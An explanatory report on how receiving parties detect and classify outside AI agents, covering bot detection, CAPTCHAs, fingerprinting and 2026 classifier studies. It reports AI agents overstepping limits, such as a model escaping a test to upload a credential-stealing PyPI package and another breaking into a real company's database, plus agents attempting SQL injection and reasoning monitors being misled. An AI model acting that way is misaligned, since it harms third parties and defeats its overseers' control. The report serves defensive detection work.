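# Detecting misbehaving AI agents from the receiving end of their actions

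## What a website, platform or cloud provider sees of an outside AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. A person gives it a job in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or collecting trade figures, and the agent carries out many of the steps on computers that belong to somebody else. Sometimes it does something there that the computers' owner does not permit, such as submitting a form it should have left alone or guessing credentials to get past a login. The owner cannot read the agent's instructions, and has to work out what is happening and how to respond from the requests, logins and files that arrive.

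Website owners have been sorting people from bots (programs that visit websites automatically) for decades, and many of the methods for recognising agents come from that work. Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, told reporters in August 2026 that bots made about 60% of requests for web pages and that traffic from AI agents had grown by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. Agents' share of all traffic is less clear, and Cloudflare's November position paper gives no figure for it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

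### Who stands behind a request

The user sets the task. The operator runs the agent, which consists of the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The developer trained the model. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for its ChatGPT agent, and an attacker who downloads a model and runs it on rented machines is both user and operator. The receiving party runs the website, platform, registry or cloud account on which the agent acts. The operator often rents its machines from a cloud provider. The agent may also send its requests through a relay, a service run by a third party, in which case the receiving party sees the relay and not the agent.

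Lee's 2025 Cloudflare post, *The age of agents*, distinguishes agents from older bots by whom they act for. A crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot fetches and indexes pages for the company that owns it. An agent looking for a cheap flight to New York works for an end user, sometimes through a remote browser from a firm such as Browserbase. Cloudflare's public bot directory labels bots "direct" if their operator controls them and "intermediary" if end users can control them.

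Intermediaries cause most of the receiving party's trouble. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) observes that servers see the intermediary, not the user behind it. VPNs and other proxies have had the same effect for years, but websites could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents. The argument concerns agents that run on someone else's servers. An agent in the customer's own browser, on the customer's own computer, is even harder to identify. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026) warns public services that such an agent may be indistinguishable from the customer.

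### What one visit leaves behind

Every request comes from an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Before the site sends a page, it and the visitor's software agree on encryption in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. This list differs between programs, so it helps identify the software. The request then carries labelled fields called headers. One header, the user-agent string, gives the name and version of the visitor's browser, but any program can send a false one.

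The server records each request in a log. A session is a series of requests that the server attributes to one visitor, usually through a login or a cookie (a small identifier that the browser sends back each time). Restricted areas require an access credential, such as a password, key or token. The log can show that a credential was valid, but this doesn't establish who held it. An alert notifies staff that some log entries match a rule or look unusual. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a site with 100,000 harmless sessions a day would raise 1,000 false alarms.

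*ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT agent was told to visit a web page that recorded every header. The user-agent string described Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. Cloudflare, which carried the site's traffic, had added fields including the visitor's IP address and country. Only one group of headers, containing a cryptographic signature and the address chatgpt.com, identified the visitor as ChatGPT agent.

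Just over a minute later, Microsoft's search crawler requested the same page, and a crawler from the Russian search engine Yandex soon visited a second test page. Willison concluded publicly that ChatGPT agent was leaking the addresses it visited. The cause was a Cloudflare setting on his own site that notifies search engines of changed pages. The log entries were genuine, but Willison, an experienced programmer, had inferred the wrong cause from their order.

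### Four questions

A receiving party wants to know four things about a visitor: whether it is automated, whether it is an AI agent, whose it is, and whether it is doing harm. A hypothetical session shows how answering one of these questions can leave the others open.

A visitor to a town library's website requests forty pages of the events calendar in twenty seconds. No person reads that fast, so the visitor is automated, but it could be a search engine's crawler or a neighbour's ten-line script. The visitor then tries to reserve a meeting room. When the form rejects the date, it picks another and adds in the remarks box that the group could also manage a Thursday if the larger room is free. A fixed script probably wouldn't do that, but an AI agent might well. The library can't tell whose agent it is, because the user-agent string is for Chrome on Windows and the IP address belongs to a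 cloud provider with thousands of customers. If the request also carried a valid signature from a well-known agent service, the library would know the operator but not which of the service's users sent the agent. Finally, the visitor changes the reservation number in the address of its confirmation page and opens twelve strangers' bookings. The twelve log lines would be the same whether it was looking for a booking that its user had lost or collecting names and telephone numbers for a fraudster.

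However, harm is sometimes the easiest of the four to judge. The library can object to the activity in those twelve lines without settling anything else, because it doesn't allow any person, script or agent to open a stranger's booking.

Knowing who operates an agent is of limited help. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity systems now being built for agents will establish who is seeking access but not whether to grant it. Akamai, which sells bot-detection products, gives the example of a properly authenticated agent that someone tricks into buying up stock during a sale under many accounts. To block that customer without blocking the agent's other users, the shop has to tell the users apart. An agent's description of itself is even weaker evidence. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, describe agents on the cloud platform of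 the Chinese company Tencent that sometimes called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, and judge that the agents were probably mistaken.

### Who records what

A receiving party's position determines how much of this it can answer. The table below covers six positions, three of which are explained here. An API is an interface that lets programs request data directly, without web pages. A package registry is a public store from which programmers' computers install ready-made software. A content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare's or Akamai's, passes traffic between websites and their visitors, keeps copies of pages near the visitors and filters out attacks.

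| Vantage point | What it typically records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Time, page, headers, form entries and account of each visit; mouse and keyboard behaviour if the page runs a script to collect it | The visitor's instructions; behind a CDN, also the original TLS handshake |
| API | Key or token, data requested, rate of calls, errors, volume returned | Mouse and keyboard behaviour, since there is no page |
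| Package registry | New accounts and their email addresses, logins, uploaded files and versions, downloads | What the package does on the machines that install it |
| CDN | IP address, TLS handshake and headers, across many websites at once | What happens inside a website's own software and database after the request arrives |
| Cloud provider hosting the target | Use of credentials to start machines or change settings; reading of stored files if the customer has switched that logging on; network connections | Most of what goes on inside the customer's own programs |
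| Cloud provider hosting the agent | The operator's account and payment details, machines in use, outgoing connections | The content of encrypted requests; whether the other side welcomes them |

The last two rows may describe the same company, but a provider may not connect one customer's complaint with another customer's machine. A relay makes activity even harder to trace, because the API's log points to the relay instead of the agent. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, counted more than 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade-statistics API that agents made through a single relay between April and June 2026.

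In a 2026 incident, the software registry PyPI and a security company each saw only a small part of what an AI agent was doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI saw a new account, registered with an address from a free email provider, and then an upload. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it before PyPI's own security systems removed it. One was the security company's malware scanner, from which the package stole credentials. The model used them to get further into the security company's systems, where this would have looked like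 the use of valid credentials. Neither PyPI nor the security company could see that there was an exercise, or that the model had earlier tried to find money for a telephone number because it needed one to register an email address. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered in this and two similar incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

### What only the developer holds

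Anthropic had the rest of the record: the prompt, every action in order, and the reasoning the model wrote between actions. For its September 2026 assessment of the incidents, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Even a large search can miss incidents. The company's first search, of about 141,000 runs, had missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident.

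A developer can also step in sooner than the receiving party, which can only refuse a request after it arrives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if a model is trying to break out of a test environment or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. All of this assumes the model runs on the developer's own service. When a developer publishes a model for download, whoever runs the copy holds the prompts and logs, and the developer may have neither.

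Written reasoning is also less reliable than it looks. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation, because it repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. By September the company considered that explanation too generous to the model. Its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer hints that the internet was real, and the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. PyPI's checks, which had no access to that reasoning and so could not be misled by it, removed the package despite their limited view of the agent.

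### Three origins of misbehaviour

Some agents overreach while doing an ordinary task. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents with brokers and estate agents, who also act for others on incomplete information and can go wrong without meaning to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of overreach by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports on one such submission. A filter discarded the tip as spam before detectives saw it, and this required no knowledge of AI. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes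 three cases in which agents failed to fetch public data by normal means and then tried to hack the site that held it, apparently without success.

Other agents mistake a real system for part of a test. The PyPI case is an example, although the model had good reason to know that the system was real. In another incident Anthropic disclosed in July, the invented company in an exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued because it assumed the exercise included it. Anthropic had searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

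The third origin is an attacker who directs the agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a case in which spies misused the company's models. An attacker can also hijack an innocent user's agent by planting text on a web page, and the requests then come from that user's account.

These three sorts of agent can look alike in the logs because they use the same techniques. Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords, pages that required no login, and SQL injection (putting database commands into a field meant for ordinary text). The agents that Cable and colleagues traced were only collecting data, but they tried SQL injection too, and human intruders have used it for decades. The web server logs much the same line each time, since what differs is the agent's instructions, which stay on the operator's side.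 IP addresses do little to tell the agents apart because all three sorts can run on rented cloud machines. In the third of Anthropic's July incidents, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one, and each of the others could have seen only its own small part of the scan.

The origin of a request hardly affects whether to refuse it, but it matters a good deal for what to do next. A developer who learns that its agent is overreaching, or that a test has accidentally reached the internet, can usually stop the activity at the source, while an attacker who loses one account will probably open another.

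## Telling automated visitors from people

A website can check a visitor's IP address, headers and encryption handshake before it sends a page. Once the page has loaded, a script can examine the browser, and the site may give a puzzle to any visitor who still looks suspicious. Behaviour takes the longest to judge because the evidence builds up over a session. Commercial bot detectors usually combine several of these signals into one score, so that a single odd reading doesn't block anyone.

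### Addresses and declared names

Public records show which network owns an IP address, so a site can tell home broadband from data centres. Few people browse the web from a data centre, but it is the easiest place to rent a machine for a bot. Reputation services also list individual addresses that have already caused trouble.

An IP address doesn't reliably identify an individual, because many people can share one, and a site that blocks a shared address blocks all of them. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) examined heavily shared addresses that belong to cloud providers. Its researchers assumed that an address sending only one user-agent string belonged to a bot, and that an address sending several served a group of people, for example through a VPN. By this rough test, 77% of the shared IPv4 addresses served people.

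Bots can also use a residential proxy service, which passes their requests through devices in ordinary homes, so the website's log shows a household's IP address instead of a data centre's. Scrapers (bots that copy a site's content) increasingly use these services to get past commercial bot detectors, according to earlier research reviewed in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026).

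The user-agent string is most useful for recognising bots whose operators want them to be recognised. OpenAI publishes its GPTBot crawler's user-agent string and IP addresses, and Castle, a bot-detection vendor, advises sites to check both. If an operator is trying to hide a bot, the string gives it away only when the operator is careless, such as by leaving the scraping software's default name in place.

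### Handshakes and headers

The program's encryption library produces the TLS handshake, so it is harder to fake than the user-agent string, which is a text field. A method called JA3 condenses the visitor's list of encryption methods and options, in order, into a short code that stays the same when the visitor changes IP address. Many simple scrapers use different encryption libraries from browsers, so their codes differ. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) gives the example of a visitor that claims to be Chrome on an iPhone but whose handshake comes from some other library.

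HTTP headers allow a similar comparison. Chrome sends its brand and version in both the user-agent string and a second header, and a bot's author who edits one may forget the other. Neither check works on a bot that drives a real copy of Chrome, because Chrome itself then produces the handshake and headers.

### What a script reads from the browser

A script on the page can read the screen size, time zone, fonts, plugins and number of processor cores from the browser, and can make it draw a hidden test image. Together the results form a browser fingerprint. Some results point directly to automation, such as the property navigator.webdriver, which is normally true when a program controls the browser. Others suggest that the browser is running on a server rather than somebody's laptop. In Castle's tests, one cloud-based AI agent failed an image test that depended on emoji and unusual fonts,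 which stripped-down servers often lack.

A bot's operator can change what its browser reports to a website. None of the three cloud-based agents that Castle tested had navigator.webdriver, the browser property that indicates automation, switched on. Privacy browsers such as Brave and Tor also alter fingerprints to prevent tracking, so an odd fingerprint may belong to a cautious person.

### CAPTCHAs

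A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out every picture of a bus. In May 2025, people still did far better than every model tested on the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), solving 93.3% of them.

The most widely used puzzles now offer little protection. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA using free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop. The models solved only about half of the individual puzzles in offline tests, but a session can present several in a row, which gives them more than one chance to pass.

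General-purpose models' scores depend heavily on the puzzles and the set-up. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles presented on uncluttered pages. It scored between 2.8% and 25.9% on the five benchmarks in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026).

AI models sometimes fail CAPTCHAs for reasons that have little to do with recognising pictures. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *CaptchaArena* that a small open model solved only 11.4% of their puzzles, mainly because it rarely submitted an answer. After training on puzzles of the same kinds, it solved 71.7%, slightly more than the best of three commercial models (69.2%) but fewer than people (94.1%). *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain on another set of puzzles, from 39.3% to 84.2% after training. An untrained model's low score therefore gives a website little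 assurance if attackers can train their own models.

New kinds of puzzle can partly restore the gap in performance between people and AI models. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 tasks that require spatial reasoning, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. In results from November 2026, people solved 94.1% of them, taking 33 seconds on average. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%. When the researchers reran one version of each task at every effort level, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2%.

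Even the lower figure, 74.1% per attempt, would make the puzzles a weak barrier on a site that allows second attempts. At least one of two attempts would succeed about 93% of the time if they were independent. The new puzzles can also be used to train models to solve them. Training on puzzles from the same generators raised a small open model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%.

An agent that can solve a CAPTCHA may still decline to. Ding and colleagues added a sentence to each model's instructions authorising it to solve the puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests, Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, declined to fill in or submit login forms to avoid bypassing authentication. A CAPTCHA may therefore stop a commercial agent but let through an attacker's less restricted one.

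Attackers were paying commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs long before AI models could. These services, some of which employ people, charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand puzzles. All seven that Ousat and colleagues tested passed the puzzle version of reCAPTCHA in every trial. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the visitor is human, because someone else may have supplied it.

### Proof of work

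Some sites make the visitor's computer do a calculation. The server sends a random value, and the browser has to find a number that, when combined with that value and run through a hash function, gives a result starting with a set number of zero bits. There is no shortcut, so the browser tries one number after another. Finding a result that starts with twenty zeros takes about a million tries on average (2 to the power of 20), while the server can check the answer in one step.

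Proof-of-work tests are meant to make bulk visits expensive. If each page takes one second of computing, a scraper that wants a million pages needs more than eleven days of processor time, while a person who opens forty pages waits forty seconds, or longer on an old phone. Passing the test shows that a visitor was willing to spend the computing time, not that the visitor is human. An AI agent on an errand may open no more pages than a person would, and its operator already pays to run a language model at every step, so another second of computing adds little to the expense.

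### Behaviour over a session

Over a session, a site can record the path of the mouse, the rhythm of typing, and the order and timing of page visits. People move the mouse in uneven curves and pause to read. A simple bot may click without moving the mouse at all or request pages at regular intervals.

Song and colleagues tested eight kinds of puzzle, accepting a correct answer only if the recorded actions, such as the path of a drag, were also plausible for a human. This requirement cut Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 88% to 23.8%. But the researchers wrote their rules for models that had no reason to imitate human movement, and a determined bot-maker would adapt. Earlier researchers had already trained programs to move the mouse in ways that reCAPTCHA accepted as human.

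A person's behaviour can also make them look like a bot. For example, someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no mouse path. Some bots do too little to be identified by their behaviour, such as those that only load a page to inflate its advertising figures.

Many websites have replaced visible puzzles with background scoring of visitors. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites for four bot-detection services and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of these used reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and rates each session from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). The CAPTCHA-solving services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, reaching the default pass mark of 0.5 in only 23% of trials on average.

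The score also depends on the account's history. AI agents that failed in a fresh browser passed in one signed in to a Google account with a long history of ordinary use. In these tests, that history affected the score more than the visitor's behaviour did.

### Imitation and contradiction

Most of these methods have become less effective because bot-makers can read about them. Bots copied browsers' names when sites checked names, and moved to residential proxies when sites blocked data centres. In one earlier experiment, a machine-learning detector caught 97% of simple bots, but its accuracy dropped to 55% on bots that altered their fingerprints.

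Detectors responded by looking for contradictions. A bot can easily claim to be an iPhone, but it must also report an iPhone's screen size, touch support and processor, and a time zone that fits its IP address, and keep all of these consistent from one visit to the next.

Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, tested this idea on bots whose origin they knew. They built a decoy website and bought visits from 20 services that advertised realistic traffic. They gave each service a different secret web address and recorded only requests to those addresses, which excluded ordinary visitors and search engines from the data. Between September and November 2023 the services sent 507,080 requests. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified each request.

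DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93% (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures), though the companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. Results varied widely between the services sending the requests, and the two detectors often missed different ones. One service got 75% of its requests past DataDome but only 10% past BotD. Address lists would have helped little, since a commercial list of suspicious addresses covered only about 16% of the addresses used.

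The bots often reported inconsistent details about themselves. Real iPhones came in 12 screen resolutions at the time, but the supposed iPhones on the decoy site reported 83. One service sold visits from Europe. Nearly all of its IP addresses were in matching time zones, but only 56% of its browsers had their clocks set to one. Other bots kept the same cookie while reporting different types of processor, which wouldn't normally change between page views on a single device.

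The researchers turned such contradictions into rules, which caught 48% of the requests that DataDome had missed and 45% of those that BotD had missed. Even with the rules added, DataDome would still have missed about 23% of all the bot traffic, and BotD about 29%. To check for false alarms, they sent another secret address to students at their university. The rules wrongly flagged about 3% of the 2,206 resulting requests, possibly because some students were experimenting with false user-agent strings.

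The study predates today's AI agents, and its bots only had to load a page. The students were a small and unusual sample of the public. The results are good evidence that disguised bots made mistakes in 2023, but they don't show how many mistakes more carefully disguised bots would make. The researchers published their rules, which bot-makers can use as a checklist.

### How many large websites block bots

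In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured how often websites block automated browsers. In late February and early March 2026, they visited the home pages of the 10,000 highest-ranked sites on a standard popularity list. They used Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, and ran each with a visible window and without one ("headless"). Playwright, an automation tool, controlled all four versions, and the researchers did not try to disguise it. They counted a site as blocking if it returned one of three error codes that commonly signal a refusal.

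Of the sites tested, 15.2% blocked headless Chromium, while between 6.8% and 7.2% blocked each of the other three versions. Most of the difference arose because headless Chromium put the word "HeadlessChrome" in its headers. The researchers revisited 798 sites that had blocked only headless Chromium, this time using the headers of an ordinary Chromium window. Of the 784 sites that responded, 75% let the browser in. The rest must have relied on something else, such as the browser's fingerprint.

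Altogether, 1,554 sites blocked at least one version. The researchers attributed 82% of these cases to bot detection, because the refusal carried a known vendor's mark or because the site refused some versions and admitted others. The remaining sites refused every version that reached them, perhaps because of the version's location or a technical fault.

Whether a site blocked visits depended much more on its network provider than on its popularity. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37% blocked at least one version, compared with 26% on Akamai's and 5% on Google's. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for customers on its free plan, so some site owners may be blocking visitors without having chosen to.

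Far more sites checked for bots than blocked them. Of the sites that loaded, 46% ran scripts that checked for at least one trace that only automation leaves, and 34% ran scripts that read navigator.webdriver, which was true in all four versions. Some scripts still checked for discontinued automation tools. Many sites evidently collect this information without acting on it, at least on the home page.

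Gundelach and colleagues list several limits of their study. All the visits came from one German data centre, whose IP addresses may have caused some of the blocks. The study covered only home pages, although sites often keep their strictest checks for logins and payments. It could not detect checks that ran entirely on the server, or sites that let the bot in but gave it a poorer page. It also had no human visitors for comparison. The figures describe how the home pages of popular sites treat an undisguised bot. A disguised bot would probably be blocked less often.

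### What AI agents change

Websites can detect older bots mostly by their unusual software and machines, but many AI agents use the same browsers as everyone else. Castle found that the handshake of OpenAI's agent matched ordinary Chrome's and its browser fingerprint had only minor oddities. Of the four agents Castle tested, only OpenAI's signed its requests.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that agents running on a person's own computer used that person's IP address, with its good reputation. An agent such as Comet also has its user's cookies and logins. The details a detector would check for contradictions are genuine, so they agree with each other. The user can also take over from the agent and hand control back mid-session, so classifying the whole visit as "person" or "bot" may be wrong. In Castle's tests, Comet was still detectable because it jumped from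 click to click without moving the mouse, but its developer could change that.

Even correctly telling a bot from a person is less useful than it used to be. Websites traditionally admitted a short list of known bots, such as search engines, and treated the rest as unwanted. Akamai argues that this division is no longer enough, because some of the traffic its customers now class as bad bots will come from agents acting for shoppers. A shop that blocks all automation would turn away a customer's agent trying to buy shoes, but would still admit a fraudster who types in stolen card numbers by hand.

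## Telling AI agents from other software, and from one another

A detector with only two labels, "person" and "bot", must classify an AI agent as one or the other. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, measured how often detectors mistake agents for people. They trained several detectors on mouse and keyboard data from people and simulated bots, then tested them on real sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. A small neural network classified 39.1% of Claude's sessions as human, and two other detectors misclassified 34.5% and 30.0%. A fourth classified none as human, but the researchers attributed this to coincidental features such as missing scroll events. When they added "agent" as a third label and retrained, the detectors recognised every agent session.

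Claude was distinguishable because it controlled the browser through Playwright, an automation tool that puts the pointer on a button and clicks without the stream of small movements a physical mouse produces. An ordinary script using Playwright would probably lack those movements too, so the experiment is better evidence that agents differ from people than from other software. The people in the data were solving CAPTCHAs while Claude did ten other tasks, which may also account for some of the difference.

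### Automation, product, harness and model

Detecting that a visitor is automated doesn't identify the product, the harness that carries out its actions or the model that chooses them. A product such as Perplexity's Comet bundles a harness with one or more models. Browser Use, an open-source harness, can run models from several companies, and one model can drive many harnesses. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that evidence about a model's family doesn't establish its exact version. It also cites work in which a company could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

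Four experiments in 2026 tried to identify agents from what a website can record. Three tried to identify the product or harness: *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) kept the harness the same and tried to identify the model. All four teams ran the agents themselves, so they knew the right answer for every session.

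| Study | Told apart | Sessions | Features | Classifier | Best overall result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven browsing agents and people | 1,000 per agent | 418 browser traits, 50 behavioural | XGBoost | F1 of 1.00 | 56 students, 546 sessions |
| *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* | Six agents, three automation tools and people | 1,370 in total | IP address, TLS handshake, browser traits | Random Forest | 99.3% accuracy | 40 visits by the researchers |
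| Kang and colleagues | Six agents and people, plus three crawlers | 30 per agent or crawler | Request timing, TLS handshake, headers, behaviour | Extra Trees | 100% accuracy, crawlers excluded | 30 people on a researcher's laptop |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models in one harness | 1,050 tasks per model | 41 features of actions and timing | XGBoost | Average F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the tasks | None |

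None of this shows whether an agent is misbehaving. The researchers gave their agents harmless errands, such as booking a flight or answering a question from Wikipedia, so the classifiers had no examples of misbehaviour to learn from.

### From a session to a prediction

Suppose that a visitor reserves a room on a library's website, and a script on the page records these events:

| Seconds after the page loads | Event |
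|---|---|
| 6.2 | The pointer appears on the "Name" box and clicks |
| 6.3 | The box changes from empty to "Reading Group", with no key pressed |
| 12.9 | The pointer appears on the "Date" box and clicks |
| 13.0 | The box changes to "14 May", with no key pressed |
| 19.4 | The pointer appears on "Reserve" and clicks |

The library's software first turns the record of the session into one row of numbers, called features. There were three clicks, no pointer movement between them, and no keystrokes although 19 characters appeared. The first click came after 6.2 seconds, and the average gap between clicks was 6.6 seconds. The software can also add the browser's fingerprint to the row.

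A classifier learns from thousands of such rows whose source is known. XGBoost, Random Forest and Extra Trees all build many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Were there any keystrokes?" and "Was the average gap longer than four seconds?" Random Forest and Extra Trees pool the trees' answers. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

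For the library's visitor, the classifier might give 0.81 to one product, 0.12 to another and 0.07 to "person", and would then report the first product. The scores always add up to one, so the classifier assigns even an agent that was absent from the training data to one of the categories it already has. A person who taps on a touchscreen and lets the browser fill in the form could also leave a record much like this one.

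The jumping pointer and the boxes that fill without typing come from the automation tool and the harness, but the pauses of about six seconds are partly the time the model takes to choose its next step, so they may help to identify the model.

Accuracy is the share of sessions that get the right label. Several of the studies also report an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Suppose there are 100 Comet sessions, and a classifier labels 90 of them "Comet" along with 30 sessions from other visitors. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 0.90, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 0.75. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 0.82. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all the agents or models.

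### Traits of the browser and the connection

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* used only browser and connection traits to identify visitors. Its data came from visits by six agents and several older tools to decoy sites, each with different defences, in January and February 2026. Its classifier correctly identified 59.6% of visits from the IP address and network alone, 45.4% from the TLS handshake alone, 93.1% from browser traits alone, and 99.3% from all three together.

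Agents that run in their operator's cloud were the easiest to identify, because they tend to use standard machines. ChatGPT agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. Wang and colleagues recorded the same values on a different website, which is good evidence that they were traits of the product at the time. Agents on the researchers' own laptops shared an internet connection and often had the same TLS handshake, so only browser traits could distinguish them.

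Several tools offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide automation, but it often made them easier to spot. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler that uses a language model, reported an older browser version than the one it was running and gave a value for one permission setting that real browsers don't use. Browser Use's cloud service normally sent its visits through home internet connections, but its stealth mode sent them from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation. Both tools passed reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background scoring system, in their ordinary modes and failed it in stealth mode.

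Wang and colleagues' classifier did less well with browser traits, reaching an F1 of 0.82. Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. The researchers had tested Atlas only on that Mac and the other two on several systems, so the classifier learned to label the shared fingerprint "Atlas". It had partly learned which computer each agent ran on. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the agents weren't running in the students' own browsers.

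Kang and colleagues found that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost the same handshakes and headers. Their classifier got an F1 of zero for Google's Gemini agent when it used only handshakes or only headers. Browser Use was easy to recognise because 89% of its requests contained combinations of header values that a real browser wouldn't send.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

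In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents and students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on an instrumented website. Each visitor had its own secret web address, as in *FP-Inconsistent*. With behavioural features alone, the F1 rose from 0.82 to more than 0.999.

The agents filled in text boxes in different ways. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages. ChatGPT agent did this with the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, even when its browser identified the computer as a Mac. Claude for Chrome changed the contents of a box directly unless instructed to type. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, pressed individual keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart. Skyvern, an open-source agent, left about ten milliseconds between keystrokes, but it typed only the last 20 characters of longer texts and inserted the rest at once. People typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one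 key before releasing the previous one.

Some agents scrolled straight to the element they wanted, probably because they could read the page's underlying code. Others moved down in short bursts, as if checking a new screenshot each time. None moved the pointer continuously between clicks. Many of these behaviors come from the harness's code and have little to do with the model's reasoning. The ten-millisecond gap, for example, is a setting in Skyvern's source code.

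The classifier's score levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone, and after about one minute with browser traits added. Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their combined classifier passed a macro-F1 of 0.60 after three requests, mostly because of handshakes and headers, and behaviour became more useful as the session went on.

The classifier's perfect final score depended partly on the test site, which had seven pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Only Browser Use and AutoGen, a Microsoft harness, clicked that button. The other four agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened and which tasks it had completed. An ordinary shop's website wouldn't provide these particular clues.

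Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier, FP-Agent, with Cloudflare's free bot controls. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's public directory and probably identified itself. A site owner who switches on "Block AI Bots" may therefore still admit most browsing agents. This doesn't mean FP-Agent is generally the better detector, because the researchers had trained it on the same seven agents and the free controls mainly target known AI crawlers and assistants.

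### Fourteen models in one harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues wanted to identify the model itself, so they ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and turns its decisions into browser actions. Each model answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, and the researchers calculated 41 features from these records.

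Macro-F1 across the 14 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The 96% in the paper's abstract is the score for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.71 on the same set. On those tasks, macro-F1 fell as the number of candidate models grew, from 0.97 with two to 0.78 with all 14.

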